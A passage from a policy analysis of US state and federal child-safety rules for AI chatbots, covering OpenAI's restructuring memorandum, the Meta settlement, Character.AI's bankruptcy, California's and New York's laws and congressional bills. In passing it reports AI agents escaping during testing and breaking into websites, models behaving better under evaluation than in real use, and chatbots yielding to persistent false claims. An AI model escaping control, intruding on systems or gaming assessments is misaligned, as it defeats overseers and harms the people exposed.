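Officials also had power over OpenAI through charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business. Attorneys general supervise charities, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could object. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, about two weeks before Garcia sued Character.AI. In 2025, under pressure from Jennings and Bonta, OpenAI changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a stated mission as well as to shareholders. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives this account.

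The deaths of users gave the officials a new argument midway through the negotiation. On 5 September 2025, ten days after the Raines sued, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". They argued that its charitable mission required it to ensure that AI is deployed safely, and said that their offices would enforce this, as Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* (2025) reports. The next month OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office (2025), which agreed in return not to object to the restructuring. Its main terms on safety and oversight are these:

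- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes, up to halting the release of a model that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- Senior executives are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
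- The nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission.

The October terms mention teenagers in only one sentence, in which OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" without naming a measure or setting a standard. Officials had cited teenagers' deaths in September, but the terms they obtained were firm on who controls OpenAI and included almost nothing specific for teenagers.

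Harm to children probably gave the officials more leverage, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. Their authority came from charity law, and OpenAI had dropped its original restructuring plan before the Raines sued. According to the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee's powers date from September 2024. The officials mostly stopped the restructuring from weakening safeguards that OpenAI already had.

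The Hugging Face attack has since exposed a gap in the arrangement, because the committee's most specific power concerns releases and the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them. *OpenAI Report Card* criticises the nonprofit for having only two directors out of 11 who sit solely on its board, the minimum that the memorandum requires. One of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline. According to the same page, the Not For Private Gain coalition, which had criticised the restructuring, questioned in November 2025 how much a few part-time directors could do.

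Bonta sued a year later under unfair competition and nuisance law. The memorandum does not affect the parties' rights in other litigation, so signing it did not weaken his legal position. The agreement gave his office regular meetings and early warning of changes, but he evidently thought he would need a lawsuit to change how OpenAI tests its models.

### The Meta settlement and what it leaves open

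The states' case against Meta is the closest precedent. In 2021 newspapers reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. In 2023, 29 states jointly sued Meta, claiming it had designed addictive products, hidden the risks and collected data on children under 13 without parental consent. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026, and Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

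Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, a very large sum for a consumer protection case but an average of less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion each year. The changes to its products may matter more. WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hire an independent auditor who can talk to the attorneys general. Both movements want independent audits of AI companies, and the states got an auditor for Meta without a new statute.

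Under one term, the daily limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules. Meta therefore loses less if its rivals refuse to change, and it has reason to want them to join. Pusateri responded to Oregon's suit by calling for policies that apply to the whole AI industry, and states could test his sincerity by offering OpenAI similar terms.

Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide them. Dayna Polehanki, a Michigan state senator who sponsored a chatbot bill, said that the settlement does not mention AI and covers only Facebook and Instagram, WVPE reports. The social media rules came nearly three years after the suit was filed, and by then children had started using AI chatbots, which the rules do not cover.

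Promises can also lapse when a company fails. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put itself up for sale. Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that its limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* (Ryan, 2026) reports that testers from New York's attorney general had recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15, although the company disputed the office's description of its safety practices. States can keep enforcing consumer protection law against a bankrupt company, but any penalties they win must be paid from the same assets as its other debts.

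The sale also included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The only bidder Character.AI named had undisclosed investors and was formed the day before it was chosen. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale before an auction set for 1 December. They objected that the proposed contract would not require the buyer to honour Character.AI's privacy commitments or users' data deletion requests. A statute that kept minors off companion chatbots would apply to whoever bought the app.

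## State chatbot laws, won and lost

California and New York have now passed laws that would apply to any new owner of an app like Character.AI, though neither state bans minors from companion chatbots entirely. It took California three bills to reach this point: SB 243, the vetoed AB 1064, and SB 1119, which became Adam's Law.

### SB 243

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 covers AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and video game characters, among others, but the definition is broad enough to include ChatGPT.

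For users of every age, the company offering the chatbot must have a procedure to stop it producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. A company can avoid knowing that a user is a minor by never checking ages. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention begin in July 2027.

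Early versions also required outside audits. TechNet, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), wrote that legislators dropped this requirement after companies explained the cost and the risk to confidential information. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, first opposed the bill but later endorsed it, saying that it avoided "an overbroad ban on AI products", CalMatters reported. Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project decided that the amendments conceded too much and switched their support to AB 1064. Mithani (2025) adds in *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* that Mothers Against Media Addiction also withdrew its support and that Newsom's office took part in the deliberations.

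The bill still passed easily after the groups withdrew, but they had a good tactical reason to leave. A weak law would let Newsom claim that he had dealt with the problem, and he did roughly that when he cited SB 243 in his veto of the stronger bill.

### AB 1064 and the veto

AB 1064 began as a broad plan to regulate children's AI. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, February 2025) described a state standards board that would have overseen the AI systems children use. Developers would have had to classify their products by risk and evaluate the riskier ones before and after release. The governor, the Senate and the Assembly would each have chosen three of the board's nine members, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Digital Policy Alert's *Leading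 Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act (AB 1064)* also lists duties to register, label and audit products.

Most of this was gone by the time the bill reached Newsom. Bauer-Kahan accepted cuts in the Assembly's spending committee, which the bill's supporters attributed to the state's budget problems. Those cuts seem to have removed the board and the audits. On 5 September, further amendments removed whistleblower protections and limits on training AI with children's personal information, and confined the bill to companion chatbots, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1064* (2025).

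The cuts removed the tools that the two movements share and left a prohibition that concerned only children. Cost was probably a major reason. A board that writes regulations needs permanent staff, whereas California's Department of Justice expected enforcement of the final version to cost about $500,000 or less.

The final bill barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six things:

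- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- taking part in erotic or sexually explicit conversations;
- putting agreement with the child ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- pursuing engagement at the expense of these safeguards.

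The Attorney General and children who suffered actual harm could have sued companies that broke the rule. The Senate passed the bill 31–6 and the Assembly gave its final approval 60–8. Attorney General Rob Bonta urged Newsom to sign, while Meta and the trade associations opposed the bill, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) and Mithani both describe an expensive industry campaign against the bill. Mithani says the campaign used social media to argue that the bill would stifle innovation in education.

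The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the opponents' main argument, that no general assistant could meet the standard. They asked what a chatbot should answer when a seven-year-old asks whether Santa is real, or a child asks whether a sick parent will die. They said companies afraid of lawsuits would exclude minors, and students would lose tutors and translation tools. Newsom agreed in his veto message of 13 October 2025. He called the behaviour the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned that the restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such tools. He added that keeping children away from AI could not prepare them for a world full of it.

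He was right about the standard. Every commercial model that Tang and colleagues tested accepted most false claims when a user persisted, so no company could honestly have promised that its chatbot was incapable of putting agreement ahead of accuracy.

The conclusion that minors would lose AI altogether is weaker. AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot as one that remembered users to personalise conversations, asked them unprompted questions about their emotions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. Because a chatbot had to do all three to meet the definition, a company could have switched off one of these features for minors and still offered them a homework tutor. It would have needed to know which users were minors, and a cautious lawyer might still have worried about an ambiguous case, but that is much less restrictive than a total ban.

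### Adam's Law

Newsom promised in the veto message to work on a new bill. Common Sense Media pursued a ballot measure with OpenAI, but the two shelved it in favour of legislation after other child-safety groups objected. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks then based SB 1119 and an identical Assembly bill partly on the measure's framework.

SB 1119 had no outside sponsor, and child-safety groups disagreed about it at first. In April 2026, Encode AI, Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported it, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed it because it did not ban chatbots from emotionally manipulating children, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). By July, Common Sense Media had joined the supporters, and the institute said it would support the bill if legislators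 amended it. Encode supported the bill but wanted it strengthened.

TechNet, the CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They objected most to the audits, to punitive damages, and to a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which they thought too subjective to apply. TechNet complained that legislators had dropped the audits from SB 243 and were now bringing them back before anyone knew whether SB 243 worked.

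Lawmakers amended the bill twice more in August. This table compares the June draft with the law Newsom signed, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes it.

| Provision | Draft of June 2026 | Law signed on 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year, once the Attorney General had written rules | First by 1 January 2029, then every two years and before risky changes |
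| What the Attorney General receives | The full audit report | A summary |
| Telling parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm | After a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
| What families can win | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages; emotional harm must be serious, financial harm above $1,000 |
| Emotional bonds | No claims to be human or conscious; no excessive sycophancy | Also no romantic interest, no claims of a special relationship, no encouraging emotional reliance |

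Industry got weaker audits and smaller damages, while child-safety groups got much of the ban on simulated intimacy that the Children's Advocacy Institute and a teachers' union had asked for. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had also recommended audits every two years, so not every weaker provision was a concession to companies.

The law's central change from AB 1064 is that a company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviour, rather than offer a chatbot incapable of harm. A company that fails to take them is liable. A careful company can meet this standard with an imperfect model, which probably explains why Newsom could sign the law. The standard also means that a family whose child received a dangerous reply must argue about whether the company's precautions were adequate.

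In California, a company that lets minors use its chatbots must assess the risks to them and document how it reduces those risks before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. Some accounts, such as Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, describe an annual assessment, which earlier drafts of the law required. Assessment before release is the better rule for a product that changes often, but a company may be tempted to call a change insubstantial to avoid the assessment.

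Minors' accounts start with notifications and long-term memory switched off, although the memory rule is looser from age 16. Use is limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. TechNet objected that the limits would also apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork, but the legislators kept the limits.

AI safety groups could use the audit provisions as a model. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the official digest, the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the Attorney General can demand the full report for cause. Companies must also publish a high-level summary. But until 2032, companies with revenue below $500 million need not file or publish summaries, which likely exempts many specialist makers of companion apps.

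Incident reporting under Adam's Law differs from what Encode and the Secure AI Project sought in frontier bills. Outsiders can report problems to the company, and the Attorney General must set up a public complaint system by 2028. National Law Review's list of the law's requirements does not include a duty for companies to report their own incidents to the state, so officials will mostly learn of harm that a user or parent has noticed.

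Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over crisis procedures, default settings, parental controls and prohibited replies, but only public officials can act on a missing risk assessment or audit.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin on 1 July. It replaces SB 243's rules for known minors, which partly answers TechNet's complaint about duplication, but keeps SB 243's suicide procedures for adults. The votes were nearly unanimous, and the co-authors included Kate Sanchez, a Republican who voted against AB 1064 in June 2025 and for the narrower version that September (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Pinterest joined OpenAI in endorsing the law, which had broader support than the social media bill that Newsom signed the same day (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting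 chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

### New York's two laws

New York acted before California. Its first companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. Companies must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. They must also have procedures for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

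Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter act on 28 October 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. It covers generative AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not anyone designed them to be companions, so it probably reaches most general chatbots. A company may not offer minors any of twelve "unsafe" features. According to The Indian Express, they include:

- presenting the chatbot as human, alive or capable of human emotions;
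- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- expressing personal opinions, making emotional appeals, or engaging in flattery or sycophancy;
- asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
- drawing on health or personal information from an earlier session;
- encouraging secrecy, isolation, self-harm or unlawful drug use;
- producing sexually explicit content;
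- pursuing engagement in ways that override safety measures.

Only New York's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Families cannot sue under it, so although New York's rules are stricter, California gives parents more power to enforce its rules.

California and New York have borrowed from each other. California's AB 1064 took its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's first law. New York's legislature then passed a new bill that built on AB 1064, and shortly afterward, in July 2026, the Children's Advocacy Institute urged California to copy it. The Assembly committee's staff suggested that Padilla align his bill with the New York bill, and the final text of Adam's Law moved in that direction, so AB 1064 influenced later legislation even though it was vetoed.

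### The free-speech objection

The industry argues that rules like these violate the First Amendment. CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025) told California legislators that minors have a constitutional right to receive information, and compared AB 1064 to a state law on violent video games that the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. In 2026 the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that a ban on excessive sycophancy was so vague that it invited censorship. New York's act is more vulnerable to that objection because it bars flattery and sycophancy without defining either.

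The staff of California's Assembly committee replied that the First Amendment protects people, and a chatbot's output is not any person's message. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. The majority held that the Constitution generally protects a platform's editorial choices even when an algorithm carries them out. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the protection may weaken as software makes more of the decisions. Programmers don't write the rules that produce each of a large language model's sentences, and nobody at the company knows in advance what those sentences will be.

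Campaigners might find that reply awkward because it depends on chatbots being unpredictable, as Nate Soares says they are, while the bereaved families' lawyers insist that the harmful behaviour followed from deliberate choices. A company could use the lawyers' account to argue that its chatbot's personality is the company's own expression. The two positions are still compatible, because a company can choose to reward flattery without choosing the chatbot's exact words. California also passed AB 316 in 2025, which stops defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

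The committee's staff added that the bill mostly targeted content that an adult could be taken to court for saying to a child. This is a strong defence of the rules on sexual content and self-harm but a weak one of the rules on flattery and opinions, since adults may lawfully flatter children and share opinions with them. The provisions on flattery and opinions are the parts of New York's act that a court is most likely to strike down.

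### Other states

Legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and on AI in areas such as healthcare since 2025, according to figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures in PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). The number overstates interest in chatbots, because it includes bills that have nothing to do with them. Mondaq counts more than two dozen child-safety bills on social media and AI that state legislatures passed in 2026 before California's September laws. That total also mixes subjects, and no similar count separates the chatbot laws by type. The main types, with examples, are these:

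| Type of law | Passed | Vetoed, failed or stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and crisis procedures | New York 2025, California SB 243, Washington HB 2225 | |
| Limits on what chatbots may do with minors | California SB 1119, New York 2026, Washington HB 2225 | California AB 1064 |
| Bans on particular products | California SB 867, on toys with chatbots | |
| Child protection plans joined to frontier rules | | Utah HB 286 |
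| Packages that combine chatbots and social media | | Michigan's bills |

Disclosure laws are the easiest to pass and require the least of companies. Washington's HB 2225 also bans sexually explicit and otherwise harmful content for minors. Its sponsor, Lisa Callan, said she would have preferred a national law but that "lives are being lost". California's SB 867 goes furthest, but only for a narrow class of products. It places a four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of toys with chatbots for children under 16.

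Michigan's package on addictive feeds and chatbots stalled despite support from bereaved parents, and was still waiting for a vote in the Republican House in mid-October. Party control does not fully explain the delay, because Utah's Republican House passed its companion chatbot bill, HB 438, almost unanimously. Combining chatbots with social media also gives a bill two sets of opponents, though there is no way to tell how much that mattered in Michigan.

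### Which AI safety groups took part

Of the main AI safety groups, only Encode AI was on the official list of supporters for either AB 1064 or Adam's Law. The Senate's September 2025 list for AB 1064 has 23 organisations, and the Assembly's July 2026 list for Adam's Law has ten. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project are on neither. Two other AI policy groups, Transparency Coalition.ai and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supported both bills, but catastrophic risk is not their main concern.

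These lists record only the organisations that wrote to the legislature, so others may have helped informally. In New York, Hochul's office cited Common Sense Media's research on teenagers to justify the 2026 act, and the Raines had lobbied state lawmakers. The Indian Express mentions no AI safety group in its account of the act, which is weak evidence that none took part. AI safety groups also had a separate frontier bill to work on in New York, the RAISE Act.

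The Secure AI Project testified for Utah's HB 286 but did not formally back California's bills that dealt only with children. AI safety groups other than Encode seem to have joined child-safety campaigns mainly when the bill also served their own purpose. That is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but child-safety groups could fairly conclude that this support is conditional.

Some of the AI safety movement's ideas reached these campaigns without its organisations' involvement. In its April letter on SB 1119, the Children's Advocacy Institute warned that the greatest threat to any risk assessment was "the AI cheating". It presumably meant that a model might behave better in tests than with real children. Researchers who test frontier models for dangerous abilities also worry about this problem. The June draft partly addressed it by directing companies to use data from actual conversations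 as well as test results.

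## Chatbot and online-safety bills in Congress

While states were passing chatbot laws, Congress had enacted none by early December 2026. Senators had introduced at least five bills on minors and chatbots, and the House had passed a package with a chatbot section.

Congress has several bills partly because senators agree on the problem but not on who should solve it. The law could keep minors off certain products, parents could decide, or companies could have to show that their products are safe. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) describes a different approach in each bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, by 22–0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parents, without dissent. Committee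 jurisdiction also adds to the number of bills. Judiciary handles crimes, which the GUARD Act would create, while Commerce oversees consumer products. Ted Cruz, who chairs Commerce, introduced the CHATBOT Act the day before Judiciary voted on the GUARD Act. Neither committee had to choose between the two bills, which made it easier for members to support one.

The harder stages come after a committee approves a bill, when the chamber's leaders decide whether it gets a vote. The Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to advance most bills, though it can pass one without a vote if no senator objects. The House needs a simple majority, or two thirds under a fast-track procedure called suspension of the rules. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it. Bills that have not completed this process by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, expire, and their sponsors have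 to reintroduce them.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Approach | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Ban on AI companions for minors, disclosure, criminal penalties | Senate calendar, 11 May |
| CHATBOT Act | Ted Cruz (R), Brian Schatz (D) | Family accounts and parental consent | Committee approval, 5 August |
| SAFE KIDS Act | John Curtis (R), Adam Schiff (D) | Risk assessments, audits, ban on advertising to children | Referral to committee, June |
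| Kim-Husted bill | Andy Kim (D), Jon Husted (R) | Parental safeguards, no romance with minors | Introduction, 30 July |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Edward Markey (D) | Limits on chatbots' memory and use of minors' data | Committee approval, 5 August |
| KIDS Act | Brett Guthrie (R), Frank Pallone (D) | Rules for platforms, with disclosure and crisis referrals for chatbots | House passage, 29 June |
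| Kids Online Safety Act | Marsha Blackburn (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Duty of care for platforms | Committee approval, 5 August |

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six weeks after bereaved parents testified to the Senate. Its main provisions would ban companies from offering minors AI companions, require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and create criminal penalties, according to a summary by Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The original bill would have required chatbots to repeat the disclosure every 30 minutes, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. Privacy groups have mainly criticised the ban's reliance on companies checking users' ages.

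The criminal provisions cover chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others. For the sexual offence, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it. A company that tested its chatbot and ignored evidence of the risk would therefore be open to prosecution, while one that never tested could try to claim it did not know, though a court might treat that as recklessness too. The revised bill raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the bill.

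Unlike California's vetoed AB 1064, the GUARD Act makes no exception for safer chatbots, so a great deal depends on what counts as an AI companion. The original definition covered any chatbot designed to facilitate simulated friendship or emotional interaction. Chuck Grassley, the Judiciary chairman, replaced it with a narrower one. A chatbot now has to simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and do so in one of two ways:

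- it persistently suggests affection for the user, or engages in exchanges in which the user discloses emotions;
- it keeps a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, Hinduja (2026), who studies young people's behaviour online, argues that this still covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He says an assistant would become a companion as soon as a teenager typed that she had had a bad day. That is a fair worry about the first test, which depends partly on what the user does. His objection to the second test, that any assistant with a name would meet it, is weaker. The chatbot must also present itself as a being or character, and an assistant that calls itself software arguably does not.

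Hinduja also points out that Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, and concludes that a ban on companion products would not have addressed the danger. But if the bill's definition covers ChatGPT, the ban would have applied to Adam, so this objection conflicts with the objection that the bill is too broad. His proposal to require safety tests that continue into long conversations is better, because safeguards often fail in such conversations and the tests would help whichever definition Congress chose.

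The GUARD Act went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, was still there in August, and has not had a floor vote. The House version, by Republican Blake Moore and Democrat Valerie Foushee, follows the older, broader text, so the two chambers would have to settle the definition again even if the Senate passed its bill.

### Family accounts, audits and a late entrant

The CHATBOT Act would require companies to offer family accounts through which parents oversee and control their children's use. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account, which would start on the most protective settings. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts, and to refer suicidal minors to crisis services. They would also have to notify the parents if the minor's account was part of a family account. Cruz gave this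 summary in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

This parental-consent model keeps homework help available and avoids most of the argument over which chatbots are companions, but it depends on attentive parents. Megan Garcia would at least have learned from a consent screen that her son was not playing a video game. The screen would do less for a teenager whose parents approve it without reading, and it might deter a teenager who is having problems with their parents from using the chatbot.

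The SAFE KIDS Act would put more of the work on companies. Curtis and Schiff, who also co-sponsored the CHATBOT Act, introduced it on 23 June. Companies would have to assess the risks before offering a chatbot to children, keep assessing them, and undergo an annual independent child safety audit with a public summary. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) also lists bans on advertising to children and on chatbots that mimic human emotions to isolate children or make them dependent. The bill closely resembles Adam's Law, although California requires audits only every two years. It has more of the procedures that AI safety groups want than the GUARD or CHATBOT Acts do, but it has only been referred to Cruz's committee, which left it off the agenda in August.

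Kim and Husted's bill would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). It resembles the GUARD Act in targeting companion behaviour and the CHATBOT Act in involving parents rather than banning minors outright. Six days after Kim and Husted introduced their bill, the Commerce Committee added two amendments by Kim to the CHATBOT Act. These may have carried over some of his bill's ideas, a common way for a late bill to have an effect without advancing.

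### The House package

The House combined its proposals into the KIDS Act, a package of 12 bills that the Energy and Commerce Committee approved on a party-line vote in March 2026. Guthrie, the Republican chairman, then negotiated with Pallone, the senior Democrat, who got stronger privacy rules and a clause letting states keep stricter laws. The House passed the negotiated version under suspension of the rules, 267–117, 11 votes more than the two thirds it needed. Republicans supported it 162–32 and Democrats 104–85, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

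The package's chatbot section, the SAFE BOTs Act, is close to California's SB 243. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) describes the SAFE BOTs Act's rules for minors. A chatbot may not claim to be a licensed professional, must disclose that it is not a person, must give details of crisis hotlines, and must suggest a break after three hours. Companies also need policies against severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, and the sale or use of drugs and gambling. Suicide is not on this list, although it is the harm that brought chatbots to Congress's attention. The KIDS Act also orders a four-year study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health. The study could supply some of the evidence missing from the current debate, but chatbots will probably have changed a great deal by the time the results are published.

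### The Senate's four bills and the duty of care

On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee took up five bills and advanced four by voice vote: the Kids Online Safety Act, the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys. The toy bill would direct federal agencies to produce a study and a plan, while California has already banned some of the toys. The fifth bill, the SCREEN Act, would require pornography sites to check ages. It won 15–13 on party lines, but too few senators attended in person for the vote to count.

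According to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*, Fairplay's executive director, Josh Golin, welcomed the Kids Online Safety Act and both main chatbot bills. *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* (Grande, 2026) reports that several senators had already called the House's package "toothless".

Their main complaint was that the House bill had no duty of care. It would require platforms to maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against listed harms. The Senate bill would require them to "exercise reasonable care" in creating and using any design feature, so an official could challenge a feature such as autoplay itself, even if the company had a sensible policy on paper. The Senate's list of harms is also longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) lists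 the additions as suicidal behaviour, eating and substance use disorders, compulsive use, and some depression and anxiety linked to compulsive use. The Senate bill also covers video games, messaging and video streaming, some of which the House bill may not cover.

Supporters of the House version say that a duty of care could breach the First Amendment. Senator Rand Paul argues that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid liability. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, warned that the House bill would shield companies in court. Her fear is somewhat overstated, because the bill expressly preserves state product liability and tort law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). A company could still tell a jury that it had followed the federal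 rules, but that would not automatically defeat a family's claim.

The main disagreement between the House and Senate has little to do with chatbots, but it is holding up the House's chatbot rules, which are in the same package. The House's platform rules cover services whose main purpose is sharing users' own content and where users can follow one another. The Senate's wider definition adds games, messaging and streaming, but the research service's summary does not mention chatbots, so the duty of care would probably not apply to ChatGPT or a stand-alone companion app. The CHATBOT and GUARD Acts are separate bills, so this disagreement is not holding them up, but they lack floor time, and some of the senators who care most about them are focusing on the Kids Online Safety Act.

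### Since August

After Paul's objection blocked the Kids Online Safety Act on 30 September, the Senate stopped legislating until 9 November. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) reports that by the end of November the bill still had no floor vote and Congress had three working weeks left. Some senators hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for decades. That would avoid a separate vote, but the House would still have to accept the text. A similar late push in 2024 failed even after Elon Musk endorsed the online safety bill.

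Democrats will control both chambers from January. Blumenthal thinks this will help the Senate version, and he may be right about the House, where Republican leaders resisted the duty of care. But the bill will have to go through committee again, without Blackburn, who is leaving to become governor of Tennessee. It will also still need 60 votes in the Senate.

COPPA 2.0, which would extend children's privacy rules to teenagers, has come closest to becoming law. The Senate passed a version in March 2026 and the House passed its own as part of the KIDS Act, but the two texts differ and have not been reconciled.

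### Which AI safety groups signed on

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists 18 supporters of the bill. Two of them also work on frontier risk: Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group that former congressman Brad Carson co-founded. The others include the American Federation of Teachers, the America First Policy Institute, Concerned Women for America and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project are not on the list, but they did not necessarily oppose the bill and may have supported another one.

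Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation gained allies whom critics could not dismiss as part of effective altruism, as they had dismissed the supporters of SB 1047. The two groups also gained a shared project with Cruz, who had championed the freeze on state AI laws and whose committee handles much of the Senate's AI legislation. But the two groups endorsed a bill whose sponsors' summaries do not mention audits, published safety plans or incident reports, and Encode had backed stricter rules in California. Supporting a weaker federal bill is reasonable if states can still go further, but less so if Congress later decides that the bill is enough.

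The GUARD Act's supporters include the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which also endorsed the CHATBOT Act and so evidently sees the two as compatible. The Alliance for a Better Future backed the House version of the GUARD Act. Neither is an AI safety group, but Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the GUARD Act, are useful to the AI safety movement because they also wrote a bill for a federal programme to evaluate and monitor advanced AI systems. They introduced that bill before the GUARD Act, so their interest in frontier risk did not come from the chatbot campaign. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote on the evaluation bill, citing AI agents that had broken into public websites. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

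Blumenthal told Tulfo and Liu in June that he and Hawley wanted to make sure AI models are safe, but that "even more important is to prevent the chatbots from exposure to children".

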